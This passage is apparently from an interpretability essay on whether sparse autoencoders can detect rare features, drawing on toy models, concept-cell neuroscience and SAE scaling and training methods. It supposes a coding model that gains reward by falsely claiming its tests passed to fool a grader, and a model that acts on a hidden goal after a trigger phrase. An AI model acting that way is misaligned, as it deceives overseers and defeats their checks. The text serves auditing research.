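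The argument from energy doesn't apply to ordinary language models. In a standard layer, the computer does the same multiplications whether a neuron's output is zero or large, and the usual training loss doesn't penalize activity. The pressure towards few active features has to come from the data, where most concepts are absent most of the time. SAEs differ because researchers add a penalty for activity.

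Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of their results would generalise to real networks. The qualitative points seem more likely to hold than the numbers. A network gains little on average from representing a rare concept, and the gain depends on how useful the concept is when it comes up.

### Importance and danger

In all of these models, the training objective determines how important a feature is. During pretraining, a language model's objective is to predict text, and the loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually come next, which is the same quantity as code length. Suppose a model has a feature for a technique that makes a pathogen more dangerous, and the feature saves 5 bits on one token in a million. It lowers the average loss by 0.000005 bits. A feature for an equally rare gardening technique that saves 5 bits lowers the loss by just as much,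 because the loss doesn't include the harm someone could do with a technique.

Barlow's 1961 paper also discussed the password hypothesis, that the senses contain detectors for particular stimuli that matter to an animal's survival. Some nerve fibres in the skin respond only to stimuli that could cause injury, and a frog's eye has cells that respond strongly to the kind of movement that triggers its hunting. An animal that fails to notice a predator may die, so evolution can favour a detector for something that rarely happens. Młynarski and Hermundstad (2018), in *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference*, formalised a related trade-off between the energy a precise code uses and the mistakes an imprecise one causes in judging what matters for behaviour. Brains may therefore represent rare dangers better than their frequency alone would suggest, but this is not evidence that language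 models do the same.

Later training with reinforcement learning can change which features are useful to a language model, because it makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Suppose that on 5% of tasks, a coding model can get a higher reward by falsely claiming that its program passed a test, provided the grader believes it. A feature for what the grader can check would then be much more useful than it was for predicting text, and it would be active far more often. Under the toy models' definitions of importance and capacity, this training should give the feature more capacity. This is a prediction, because none of the experiments with those models used reinforcement learning.

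Some safety training should have a similar effect by design. If developers reward a model for refusing to help with biological weapons, recognising such requests becomes important to the objective, so training favours representing them clearly. The same training does much less to favour a feature for the model's own undetected misconduct, since developers can't reward or punish what they don't notice. But if the misconduct earns a reward, the features that help the model carry it out become important. Those features might represent the grader's weaknesses or the wording of a convincing report, rather than deception itself.

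Training can also increase how much a model uses a feature without giving that feature more capacity. For example, harmful fine-tuning made GPT-4o's toxic persona latent more active, but the SAE had already learned that latent from ordinary text. If reinforcement learning works the same way, a model that starts to deceive its graders may rely on deception features it first learned from fiction and news. These features would be common enough for an ordinary dictionary to contain.

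## What recordings from brains show about sparse codes

Brains must represent a huge number of things with limited resources. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether single neurons represent single people or objects. They have also worried that their electrodes were missing the neurons that fire least, much as an auditor might worry about what a sparse autoencoder has missed.

### Neurons that respond to one person

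The best-known examples of very selective neurons come from people with severe epilepsy. When drugs fail to control the seizures, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brain for about a week to find where the seizures start, and patients can take part in experiments during that time. Many of these electrodes are in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

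In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients. In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, each shown six times for one second. In a later session, the researchers showed several different pictures of whatever had made a neuron respond. They recorded 993 units. A unit is a set of spikes that seem to come from one neuron or a few close neighbours. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and those responded on average to just 2.8% of the pictures.

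One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but not to pictures of other people or of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. A photograph and a name have no visual features in common, so the unit seems to have responded to the person. Fifty-one units responded to different pictures of the same person, animal, landmark or object. Neuroscientists call neurons like these concept cells.

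The researchers did not conclude that each cell stands for one concept. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects, and the patients had time to see only a tiny fraction of the things they knew. The researchers were also suspicious of how quickly they had found pictures that worked, because if a cell responded to only one thing, a set of a hundred pictures would almost certainly leave it out.

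### How many things one cell responds to

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated $a$, the fraction of the things a person can recognise that a given cell responds to. If a person can recognise $U$ things, a cell that responds to only one of them has $a = 1/U$.

Suppose the patient looks at $S$ pictures and the cell responds to $s$ of them. If every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives this probability density for $a$:

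$$p(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

Recording from a single cell reveals little about $a$. If the cell responds to none of 100 pictures, there is a 95% chance that $a$ is below 2.9%. If the person can recognise 10,000 things, the cell might respond to just one of them or to more than 200.

Waydo and colleagues therefore pooled the units recorded in each session. They counted how many units responded to at least one picture and how many pictures drew a response from at least one unit, then worked out which values of $a$ would make those counts likely. They had to assume that the units respond independently and all have the same $a$. They averaged the results of 34 sessions, with 1,425 units in total. When a response had to be at least five standard deviations above a unit's normal activity, the most likely value of $a$ was 0.23% and the mean was 0.54%. With a threshold of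 three standard deviations, these rose to 0.70% and 1.2%. They concluded that $a$ is probably between 0.2% and 1%.

A value of 0.54% is far too high for one cell per concept. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so at that value each cell responds to about 50 to 150 of them. A rough calculation supports this. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit stood for one of 10,000 objects, only about one session in three would contain any responsive unit, but the average session had 7.9 responsive units.

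By the same estimate, a typical picture activates about 5 million of the region's billion or so neurons. This is compatible with one concept per cell, because millions of cells could respond to the same concept. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh (2018), in *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns*, point out that local and distributed codes differ in how many things each neuron responds to. They also found that a single simulated neuron could learn to respond to about 40 unrelated patterns and still ignore random input. A cell that responds to dozens of things can therefore be useful if other cells help tell those things apart.

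Waydo and colleagues described their estimate as an upper bound because the electrodes may have missed many silent neurons, and because the pictures showed things the patients knew well, which may draw more responses than unfamiliar things. They also considered that the cells might signal how recent or familiar something is. In that case, a cell might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the patient is currently keeping track of in memory.

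One of their checks also hints at a problem with the assumption that all cells have the same $a$. With $a$ at 0.54%, an average session should have had 15.9 responsive units, about twice as many as the researchers found. Yet the number of pictures that drew a response was close to the prediction (16.4, compared with 17.9), so fewer cells than expected produced most of the responses.

### The nearly silent majority

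Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, dropped that assumption. They used published counts from 1,194 units in the hippocampus, recorded while patients looked at an average of 97 pictures. In their simplest model, every unit responds to the same share of pictures, and the best fit is 0.26%. In their main model, 6% of units respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 94% respond to only 0.1%. Those values lead to the following predictions:

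| Pictures a unit responded to | Units observed | Predicted with one population | Predicted with two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 18 |

The simple model can't explain why so many units responded to no pictures while 15 responded to four or more. Adding a population of silent units improved the fit, but the model still predicted too few units with exactly one response. The model with two active populations also fitted the data from the entorhinal cortex, the main source of the hippocampus's input. It fitted the amygdala data less well and the parahippocampal cortex data badly.

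A typical unit in the majority responds to an average of about 0.1 pictures per session. No experiment on one such unit could have established this, but more than a thousand units together produce enough responses to estimate the rate. Some units combine the spikes of two or more neurons, which makes them look more responsive than each neuron is. When Magyar and Collins allowed for this, the majority grew to 96% of neurons and its response rate fell to 0.06% of pictures.

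Even that may be too high for one cell per concept. Magyar and Collins use this relationship:

$$\text{share of pictures} = \frac{\text{concepts active at once} \times \text{concepts per cell}}{\text{total number of concepts}}$$

If a person stores a million concepts, counting individual memories, then 0.06% implies that the number of concepts each cell takes part in, multiplied by the number each picture activates, is 600. A cell would take part in 600 concepts if each picture activated only one, or 30 if each picture activated 20. It could take part in just one only if each picture activated about 600. Pictures probably do activate some related concepts. In a later test, the Jennifer Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series, so the unit might have represented a memory of the show.

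The figure for the majority is also only an average. If half of those cells never responded and the other half responded to 0.2% of pictures, the counts would be almost the same. The data therefore can't rule out a smaller group of cells that each stand for one concept.

Testing a cell directly would mean showing the patient a large share of everything they know. At the 2005 experiment's six seconds of viewing per concept, 10,000 concepts would take nearly 17 hours without a break, and a million would take 69 days. The electrodes in that experiment stayed in for 7 to 10 days, and the researchers couldn't always be sure of recording the same neurons for more than a few hours.

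These experiments also reveal little about how the brain represents things a person rarely encounters, because researchers chose most of the pictures for patients to recognise. A cell that responds only to a patient's sister is sparse in that few pictures activate it, but the patient may see her every day. Auditors are interested in concepts that seldom come up at all.

### Evidence for shared and graded codes

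Other recordings show single neurons responding to several related things. Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, repeated each picture 25 to 35 times so that they could compare a unit's responses precisely. Of 81 responsive units, 37 responded to more than one picture, and in most cases the pictures were related. One unit responded to a Boeing aircraft, the inside of an aircraft cabin, and Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the film *Airplane!*. When two pictures activated the same unit, the strength of its response differed significantly in only 14% of pairs. Someone reading only the aircraft unit would learn that something related to aircraft was present, but not which thing.

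Neurons in the medial temporal lobe also respond in a nearly all-or-nothing way to different pictures of one person. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020), a decoder using a single unit's activity could distinguish between such pictures for only 7 of 35 units. Responses to the person's written or spoken name differed more often from responses to the pictures. The paper contrasts this with the visual areas that feed the medial temporal lobe, where responses are graded. For example, a neuron that prefers a certain face may fire less as the face turns away, so the strength of its response carries information about the view.

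*Invariant visual object recognition*, a review of models of vision, describes the code in these visual areas as sparse and distributed. Each neuron responds to a small proportion of objects, firing at a range of rates, and the brain combines the responses of many neurons to identify an object. Some published figures make such codes look much less sparse than those in the hippocampus. Waydo and colleagues cite a value of about 33% for neurons in one part of the monkey's temporal lobe, compared with their own estimate of under 1%.

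Magyar and Collins warn that such comparisons can be misleading, because the monkey figure comes from a different measure, the ratio that the formula for lifetime sparseness subtracts from 1. A neuron that fires one spike for each of 99 pictures and ten spikes for the hundredth responds strongly to 1% of the pictures, but this measure gives 60%, mostly because of the weak responses. It could be an excellent detector for the hundredth picture.

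Researchers have also found distributed codes in the hippocampus. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* applied a decoding model to 721 neurons and found that information about five categories of picture was spread across groups of neurons. This is compatible with concept cells, because a cell that responds to one actor also provides some evidence that the picture shows a person. A decoder for broad categories can therefore use many cells that each respond to something narrower.

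A recent experiment suggests how a brain could represent unusual combinations without a separate cell for each one. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) asked 16 patients to compare pairs of pictures. Before each pair, the patient saw a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", which set the context. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded differently to different pictures and 200 to different questions, and most of the picture neurons were unaffected by the question. For example, one neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question was, and another fired for any picture after "Older?".

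Only 50 neurons, a small minority, responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was about brightness. Three would be expected by chance. To represent a biscuit in the context of age, the brain mostly used one group of neurons for the biscuit and another for the question. The experiment could have missed some combination neurons, since each session had only 20 combinations and the researchers had chosen pictures that some neuron already responded to. Still, the result is a biological example of what Templeton and colleagues suggested about Claude, which might represent New York City with a combination of broader features instead of a dedicated one.

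### The neurons that electrodes missed

In the older method of recording a neuron, researchers pushed a metal electrode slowly through the brain until it picked up strong activity. Levenstein and Okun (2022) explain in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* that this favoured neurons that fire a lot. An electrode tip has hundreds of neurons within range, so the need to search suggested that such neurons were unusual.

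Newer electrodes stay in one place and record whatever is nearby. Spike-sorting software then assigns the spikes to neurons by grouping those with similar shapes. A neuron that fires only a few times produces a small group, which the software can easily overlook or merge with another. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) estimates that a single electrode should pick up about a hundred identifiable neurons, while researchers generally report fewer than ten.

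The electrode may have killed or damaged some of the missing neurons, and the body of the probe may block signals from others. Sorting errors also account for some. In one test, three experts sorted simulated recordings of 2 to 20 neurons. They did almost perfectly when there were only a few neurons, but never found more than about eight to ten. They most often missed the neurons that fired least.

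The remaining explanation is that many neurons hardly fire. According to Levenstein and Okun, Shoham and colleagues suggested that more than 90% of the neurons in the cortex might be silent, and called this a "dark matter" problem. Olah later made the same comparison for undiscovered features. Neuroskeptic (2019), in *Silent Neurons*, was not convinced by the stronger claim that most neurons in the brain are permanently silent. No recording of limited length could prove that a neuron never fires.

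To count silent neurons, researchers needed methods that could find a neuron without waiting for it to fire. In juxtacellular and cell-attached recording, they place the tip of a fine glass pipette against a single cell. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, used this approach in awake rats. Most of the neurons fired slowly and a few were very active, with a continuous range of rates in between.

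A juxtacellular study of the part of the mouse cortex that handles whisker touch found that only 14 of 106 neurons were silent, meaning they fired less than once every 100 seconds. Based largely on that study, Levenstein and Okun estimate that about 15% of neurons in the mouse's sensory cortex are silent, 25% fire between once every 100 seconds and once a second, and 25% fire more than ten times a second. They call dark matter in the cortex a "non-problem" because most of the missing neurons were firing, but too slowly for older methods to identify.

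Modern multi-electrode probes have reduced the bias but not removed it. In recordings from one widely used type of probe, the slower half of the neurons produced 8.7% of the spikes, compared with 4.1% in the juxtacellular study. The two sets of recordings came from different parts of the cortex, but we would expect such a gap if the probes still miss some slow neurons. Calcium imaging makes neurons visible under a microscope whether or not they are active, and it also shows a wide spread of activity levels. When Levenstein and Okun were writing, it could not detect single spikes, so it could not measure exactly how slowly the slowest neurons fire.

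Sparsity also depends on the part of the brain. In *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration*, Diamantaki, Frey and colleagues (2016) made juxtacellular recordings in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampal region, while rats explored. Of the 190 neurons, 163 were silent. The real share is probably higher, because the researchers often discarded recordings of silent cells. The silent neurons they examined were healthy enough to fire when injected with current, and some might have fired if the rats had explored a different place.

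Neurons with low firing rates can also be important. In rodent experiments reported by NYU Langone, some of the neurons that were least active during a task may have mattered most for doing it correctly. *'Silent' neurons in the sensory cortex can be recruited* (Fadelli, 2024) describes work on mice in which silent neurons could help with sensory processing.

Firing rarely is different from responding to few things, though. A neuron might fire once a second all day and respond strongly to only one person. When the patient wasn't looking at a picture, the Jennifer Aniston unit fired about once every 35 seconds, which is enough to count as active in the mouse study. The juxtacellular results therefore show that most cortical neurons fire, but not what share are highly selective.

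### How far the comparison with dictionaries goes

Spike-sorting software can miss neurons that rarely fire, because it needs enough spikes from a neuron to recognise their shape. Sparse autoencoders can miss rare features for a similar reason, since they need enough examples of a feature to learn a latent for it. The neurons and features that researchers can study most easily are therefore not typical of the rest. Researchers also interpret both neurons and latents by looking at what activated them, so an interpretation can depend on which inputs they tried. For example, the picture of Lisa Kudrow changed what the Jennifer Aniston unit seemed to mean.

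However, when electrodes miss some neurons' activity, better recording methods can find those neurons, as glass pipettes did in the cortex. Better recording wouldn't help an auditor, who already has every activation and lacks only the list of features. So although most of the cortex's dark matter turned out to be neurons that fire slowly, that is no reason to expect undiscovered features to be as easy to account for.

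Concept cells are also single neurons, whereas a feature in a model can involve many. Brain recordings are therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a deception feature, whether they show concept cells or distributed codes.

Researchers can run a network again on any input, which is its greatest advantage over a brain as a subject of study. A test that would take 69 days with a patient is practical with a model, which doesn't get tired or remember the previous picture. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh note that researchers can measure an artificial network's responses to huge numbers of images and create images that activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. An auditor who suspects that a latent represents deception can check whether it also responds to any of a million texts on other subjects. But these tests still depend on someone supplying the right input. If a model acts on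 a hidden goal only after a particular phrase, a million texts without that phrase may be no more useful than a hundred pictures that leave out the one person a cell responds to.

The method of Magyar and Collins might work on dictionaries too. Researchers could count how many latents fire on zero, one, two or more texts in a large sample, and use the counts to estimate how many supposedly dead latents are just rare. Magyar and Collins could tell that most neurons in the hippocampus respond to about one picture in a thousand without knowing what any of them respond to. Similarly, an auditor could estimate how many rare latents a dictionary contains, but couldn't tell from the counts whether any of them represents something dangerous. The estimate would also leave out every feature the SAE had never learned a latent for.

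## How large a dictionary must be, and what it must be trained on

A dictionary can lack a latent for a rare concept because more common concepts took up all its latents, or because no latent learned to detect the concept during training. If the dictionary is too small, auditors need a larger one, and Olah may be right that some features are too rare to reach. If the training was inadequate, a better method or better-chosen text might find the same features without a billion latents.

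### Sharing out the latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reduce SAE training to the problem of sharing out $N$ latents. In their simplest case, a feature is either absent or present at full strength, each latent serves one feature, and features don't overlap. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it is present. A feature with a latent adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is less than 1. If feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, giving it a latent lowers the average loss by

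$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

A second latent for the same feature adds no benefit, so the best dictionary has one latent for each of the $N$ most common features and none for the rest.

The frequency of the rarest of these features depends on how quickly frequencies fall with rank. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is a tenth as common as the first. If feature frequencies do the same, then $p_i = c/i$, where $c$ is the frequency of the most common feature, and the rarest feature with a latent has a frequency of $c/N$. Since $c$ can't exceed 1, the rarest feature with a latent in a dictionary of a million occurs, on average, at most once in a million tokens.

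The thresholds in Claude 3 Sonnet were close to one divided by the number of live latents, so the live latents did about as well as the model allows. The dead latents were the obvious waste. If all 34 million latents in the largest dictionary had been live, the threshold would have been about a third as high. That would have helped, but a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would still have been far below the threshold.

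The answer changes a great deal if frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law. Michaud and colleagues write the general case as $p_i = c\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $\alpha = 0$ is Zipf's law. Reaching a feature of frequency $f$ then takes $(c/f)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ latents. With $c = 1$, the numbers are:

| $\alpha$ | Latents needed to reach one in a million | Latents needed to reach one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
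| 0 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0.1 | 280,000 | 150 million |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 million |

When frequencies fall steeply, fewer features are more common than the rare one, so a smaller dictionary can include it. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ for the features of a real language model. The Claude results suggest a value near 0, but they cover only four categories of concrete nouns.

Ordering features by frequency also assumes that every missing feature adds the same error each time it occurs. If some features are stronger than others, the order should depend on frequency multiplied by the error that a latent would remove. A rare feature with unusually large activations could then get a latent before a more common but weaker one.

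### When common features take the extra latents

The rule of one latent per feature can fail for features with several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. When they trained SAEs on points around a circle, adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. An SAE that used this many latents on a common feature might have none left for rare ones.

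Suppose the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, so that a small $\beta$ means the loss keeps falling slowly as latents are added. One more latent for feature $i$ then saves an amount proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. At the best allocation, this saving is the same for every feature that has latents, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that the SAE finds still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

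$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times larger finds only about 25 times as many features.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated the case in which the most common feature is a manifold and every other feature needs just one latent, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. With $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the 97-millionth latent on the manifold lowers the loss by $0.05 \times (97\text{ million})^{-1.05}$, and a latent for the three-millionth feature lowers it by $(3\text{ million})^{-1.5}$, both multiplied by the frequency of the most common feature. Before that multiplication, each is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, so moving latents from the manifold to rarer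 features would not lower the loss further.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, since they know neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$. One estimate, which they call highly speculative, takes $\alpha$ from the rate at which language models improve with size and gives 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the study. If $\beta$ is 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger would find about 92 times as many features with $\alpha$ at 0.07 and about 37 times as many with $\alpha$ at 0.34, so the problem could be negligible or serious.

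Their experiments also give reason to doubt that it is serious. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions had a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss kept improving up to at least 10,000 latents. But real features vary in strength, so their points lie at different distances from the centre. When the researchers added this variation, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider this probably the strongest argument against the pathological case. It also fits the weekday experiments of Gupta and colleagues, in which uncertainty about the day moved activations towards the centre.

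If many latents shared a manifold, their directions should be nearly identical. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found few. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, every one of the closest pairs they examined included a dead latent. An SAE for an image network had more near-identical latents, though these could be duplicates. So there is little evidence so far that manifolds keep rare features out of dictionaries for language models.

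### Why rare features learn slowly

The allocation model gives the best possible dictionary, but training may stop well short of it. Suppose a latent's direction $d$ should match a feature's direction $d^*$, and the feature is present at strength 1 on a share $p$ of tokens. The average loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}p\|d-d^*\|^2$, and its gradient is

$$p\,(d-d^*)$$

Gradient descent moves $d$ against this gradient, so the gap between the two directions shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta p t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If a feature is 1,000 times rarer, the gap takes 1,000 times as long to shrink by the same fraction, because only tokens where the feature is present update $d$.

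Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, proved a version of this for a whole dictionary. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of the latents' directions and $\Phi^*$ the matrix that minimises the loss. Let $E$ be a matrix that records how often each pair of latents is active together, with each latent's own frequency on the diagonal. If the latents' activities are held fixed while the directions change, gradient descent follows

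$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\eta\,(\Phi-\Phi^*)\,E$$

The theorem states that the slowest combination of latents then takes at least $p_{\max}/p_{\min}$ times as long to learn as the fastest, where $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the frequencies of the most and least common latents. Under Zipf's law, the most common of 16,384 features is 16,384 times as common as the rarest, so the slowest combination takes at least 16,384 times as long.

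Most SAE training is less lopsided than this because it uses Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. That size is roughly proportional to the square root of a feature's frequency, so Adam removes only part of the disadvantage. In a simplified case where the latents' activities are known and the divisor is fixed, Vafaii and colleagues put the lower limit on the remaining disadvantage at a factor of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. That is still enough to leave rare features half-learned long after the common ones are learned.

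Natural gradient descent adjusts each step for its effect on the probabilities that a model assigns to the data. Here, that means multiplying the update by the inverse of $E$, which leaves

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\eta\,(\Phi-\Phi^*)$$

Every combination now learns at the same rate, however rare its features are. This holds exactly only while the activities stay fixed and the method's estimate of $E$ matches its true value for the current batch of data.

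The correction makes better use of the examples but doesn't supply more of them. A feature that occurs on one token in a million would appear in only about one of every 245 batches of 4,096 tokens. No learning rule can get information about that feature's direction from the other batches.

### BeFOND

Vafaii and colleagues built this correction into BeFOND, an SAE with no encoder. A standard encoder calculates each latent's activity in one pass, usually from a single weighted sum of the activations. BeFOND instead starts with an estimate of which latents are active and revises it repeatedly. Active latents suppress others with overlapping directions, so that two latents don't both respond to the same evidence.

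Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet grass could mean that it rained or that a sprinkler was on. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass is just as wet. In Vafaii and colleagues' example, the correct probability for the sprinkler falls from 29% to 3% when the roof is also wet. The best encoder that uses one weighted sum per latent gives 14% and 6%, while BeFOND gives 23% and 2%. Most of the false alarms from a rare feature's detector can come from overlap with common features, and explaining away lets the common features account for that signal.

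BeFOND was tested on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial activations in which the true features are known. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some of the features tend to occur together. The most common feature is present in 40% of samples and the rarest in about one in 2,000. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, enough for one per feature, so the test measured how well the SAEs learned the features rather than whether their dictionaries were large enough.

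The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when its latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present), so it is high only if both are high. The table gives the average F1 for the rarest quarter of the features. Retuning included a learning rate that fell towards the end of training and measures to prevent or revive dead latents.

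| Method | Original settings | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka, which trains small dictionaries inside larger ones | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time | 0.82 | Not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | Not applicable |

BeFOND did best, but the retuning results in the right-hand column may matter more. Retuning raised the Matryoshka SAE's score from 0.41 to 0.85 with the same dictionary size and about the same amount of data, a larger gain than the remaining step to BeFOND. It also reduced JumpReLU's dead latents from about half of the total to 367. On this benchmark, poor training caused much of the SAEs' apparent weakness.

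Vafaii and colleagues also compared BeFOND with versions that learned the directions with ordinary gradients. After 1,000 updates, BeFOND's F1 for rare features was 0.28, higher than these versions reached after 100,000. Each version was tuned separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient rule. Explaining away also helped, especially when features overlapped heavily. In a test that packed the same number of features into 256 dimensions, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.69 with suppression between latents and 0.28 with no interactions between them.

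The benchmark's rare features are common compared with the concepts an audit may need to find. Training used about 200 million samples, so even the rarest feature appeared roughly 100,000 times. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have a good chance of never appearing in that much text.

### Results on a language model

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents for Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. They compared these with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, whose dictionary of the largest size was trained on 8 billion tokens. In one test, a probe could use only one latent for each of the 113 classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope dictionary after training on about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth as many as Gemma Scope used.

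That ratio overstates BeFOND's data efficiency. A conventional Matryoshka SAE that Vafaii and colleagues trained on the same 50 million tokens also matched Gemma Scope, with an accuracy of 77.4%. So a conventional SAE needed at most 50 million tokens, rather than Gemma Scope's 8 billion, to do as well on this test. BeFOND reached 78.9% by the end of training. When the probe could use five latents, the methods were nearly equal.

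The advantage was clearer on RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without altering the others. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best conventional SAE trained on the same data and 0.756 for Gemma Scope. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 524,288 latents also raised BeFOND's accuracy with one latent by 1.8 percentage points, and that of the two main conventional designs by about 0.6. Part of the levelling-off in conventional dictionaries therefore seems to come from training rather than from a lack of further features to find.

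The Gemma results don't separate rare concepts from common ones, so they don't show that BeFOND finds rare features in a language model. A one-in-a-billion concept has about a 95% chance of not occurring in 50 million tokens. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data. The measured speeds imply that training the largest dictionary on 50 million tokens with eight high-end graphics processors would take about 14 hours with BeFOND and one hour with BatchTopK. An auditor with a fixed budget would have to choose between learning better from each token with BeFOND and training on many more tokens with BatchTopK. For the rarest concepts, the extra tokens might help more.

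### Choosing the training text

Auditors can also make a rare concept more common by changing what the SAE trains on. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens occurs about 1,000 times in a model's training text of a trillion tokens. If a search could gather all those passages into a collection of 14 million tokens, the concept would occur once in 14,000 tokens. Under the allocation model with Zipf's law, a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents could then include a latent for it.

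Muhamed and colleagues use this idea in their specialised SAEs. They start with an ordinary SAE and a small sample of text on the chosen subject, search a large collection for similar text, and train the SAE further on what they find. Anthropic did something similar with bioweapons text, but used synthetic text and added it to the general training mixture.

For physics, Muhamed and colleagues began with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from a general web collection. They then measured how well Gemma 2B still predicted physics text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations. All the specialised SAEs did better than one trained further on the whole collection. Dense retrieval, which uses a neural network to compare passages by meaning, worked better than keyword search. Keyword search did particularly badly on physics questions and instructions,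 which look different from papers. Re-ranking the retrieved passages by their estimated influence on the SAE's training improved results slightly further. The methods ranked in the same order in experiments with toxic text.

Better prediction of physics text could come from common physics words alone, so it doesn't prove that the SAE learned rare physics concepts. To check, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promoted in the model's output. The specialised dictionary's lists included a larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than the general dictionary's did. This is encouraging, but a token is only a rough stand-in for a concept, especially one like deception that has no fixed vocabulary.

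Even a specialised SAE favours the most common concepts in its subject, because ordinary training minimises the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted risk minimisation, which replaces the average with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$ of a batch of $n$ tokens, and $t$ sets the tilt. As $t$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one badly reconstructed token has a loss of 10. In an ordinary average, that token has 0.1% of the influence on the next update. With $t = 1$, it has 89%.

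Tilted training covered more of the rare tokens and produced latents whose written descriptions better predicted when they fired. The latents also tended to be broader, so they are better for detecting that something is present than for identifying or editing it precisely. Very high tilts can make training slow and unstable. The tilt also gives more weight to whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, which could be garbled web text rather than a rare dangerous concept.

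The paper's headline result comes from a specialised SAE trained with the ordinary loss. The researchers took a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They used SAEs to find and remove latents related to gender, then tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy for the worst-performing group was 76.0% with the general SAEs and 88.5% with the specialised ones. After the researchers retrained the edited classifiers, the gap shrank from 12.5 percentage points to 0.5, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%.

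This is good evidence that the choice of training text can matter more than dictionary size. When the researchers cut the dictionaries to an eighth of their width, worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6% with the general SAEs, but further training on specialised text raised it to 78.8%, slightly above the full-sized general SAEs. The result is weaker evidence about rare concepts, because gender is one of the most common things that biographies convey. The researchers also chose which latents to remove using labelled examples from all four groups, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have.

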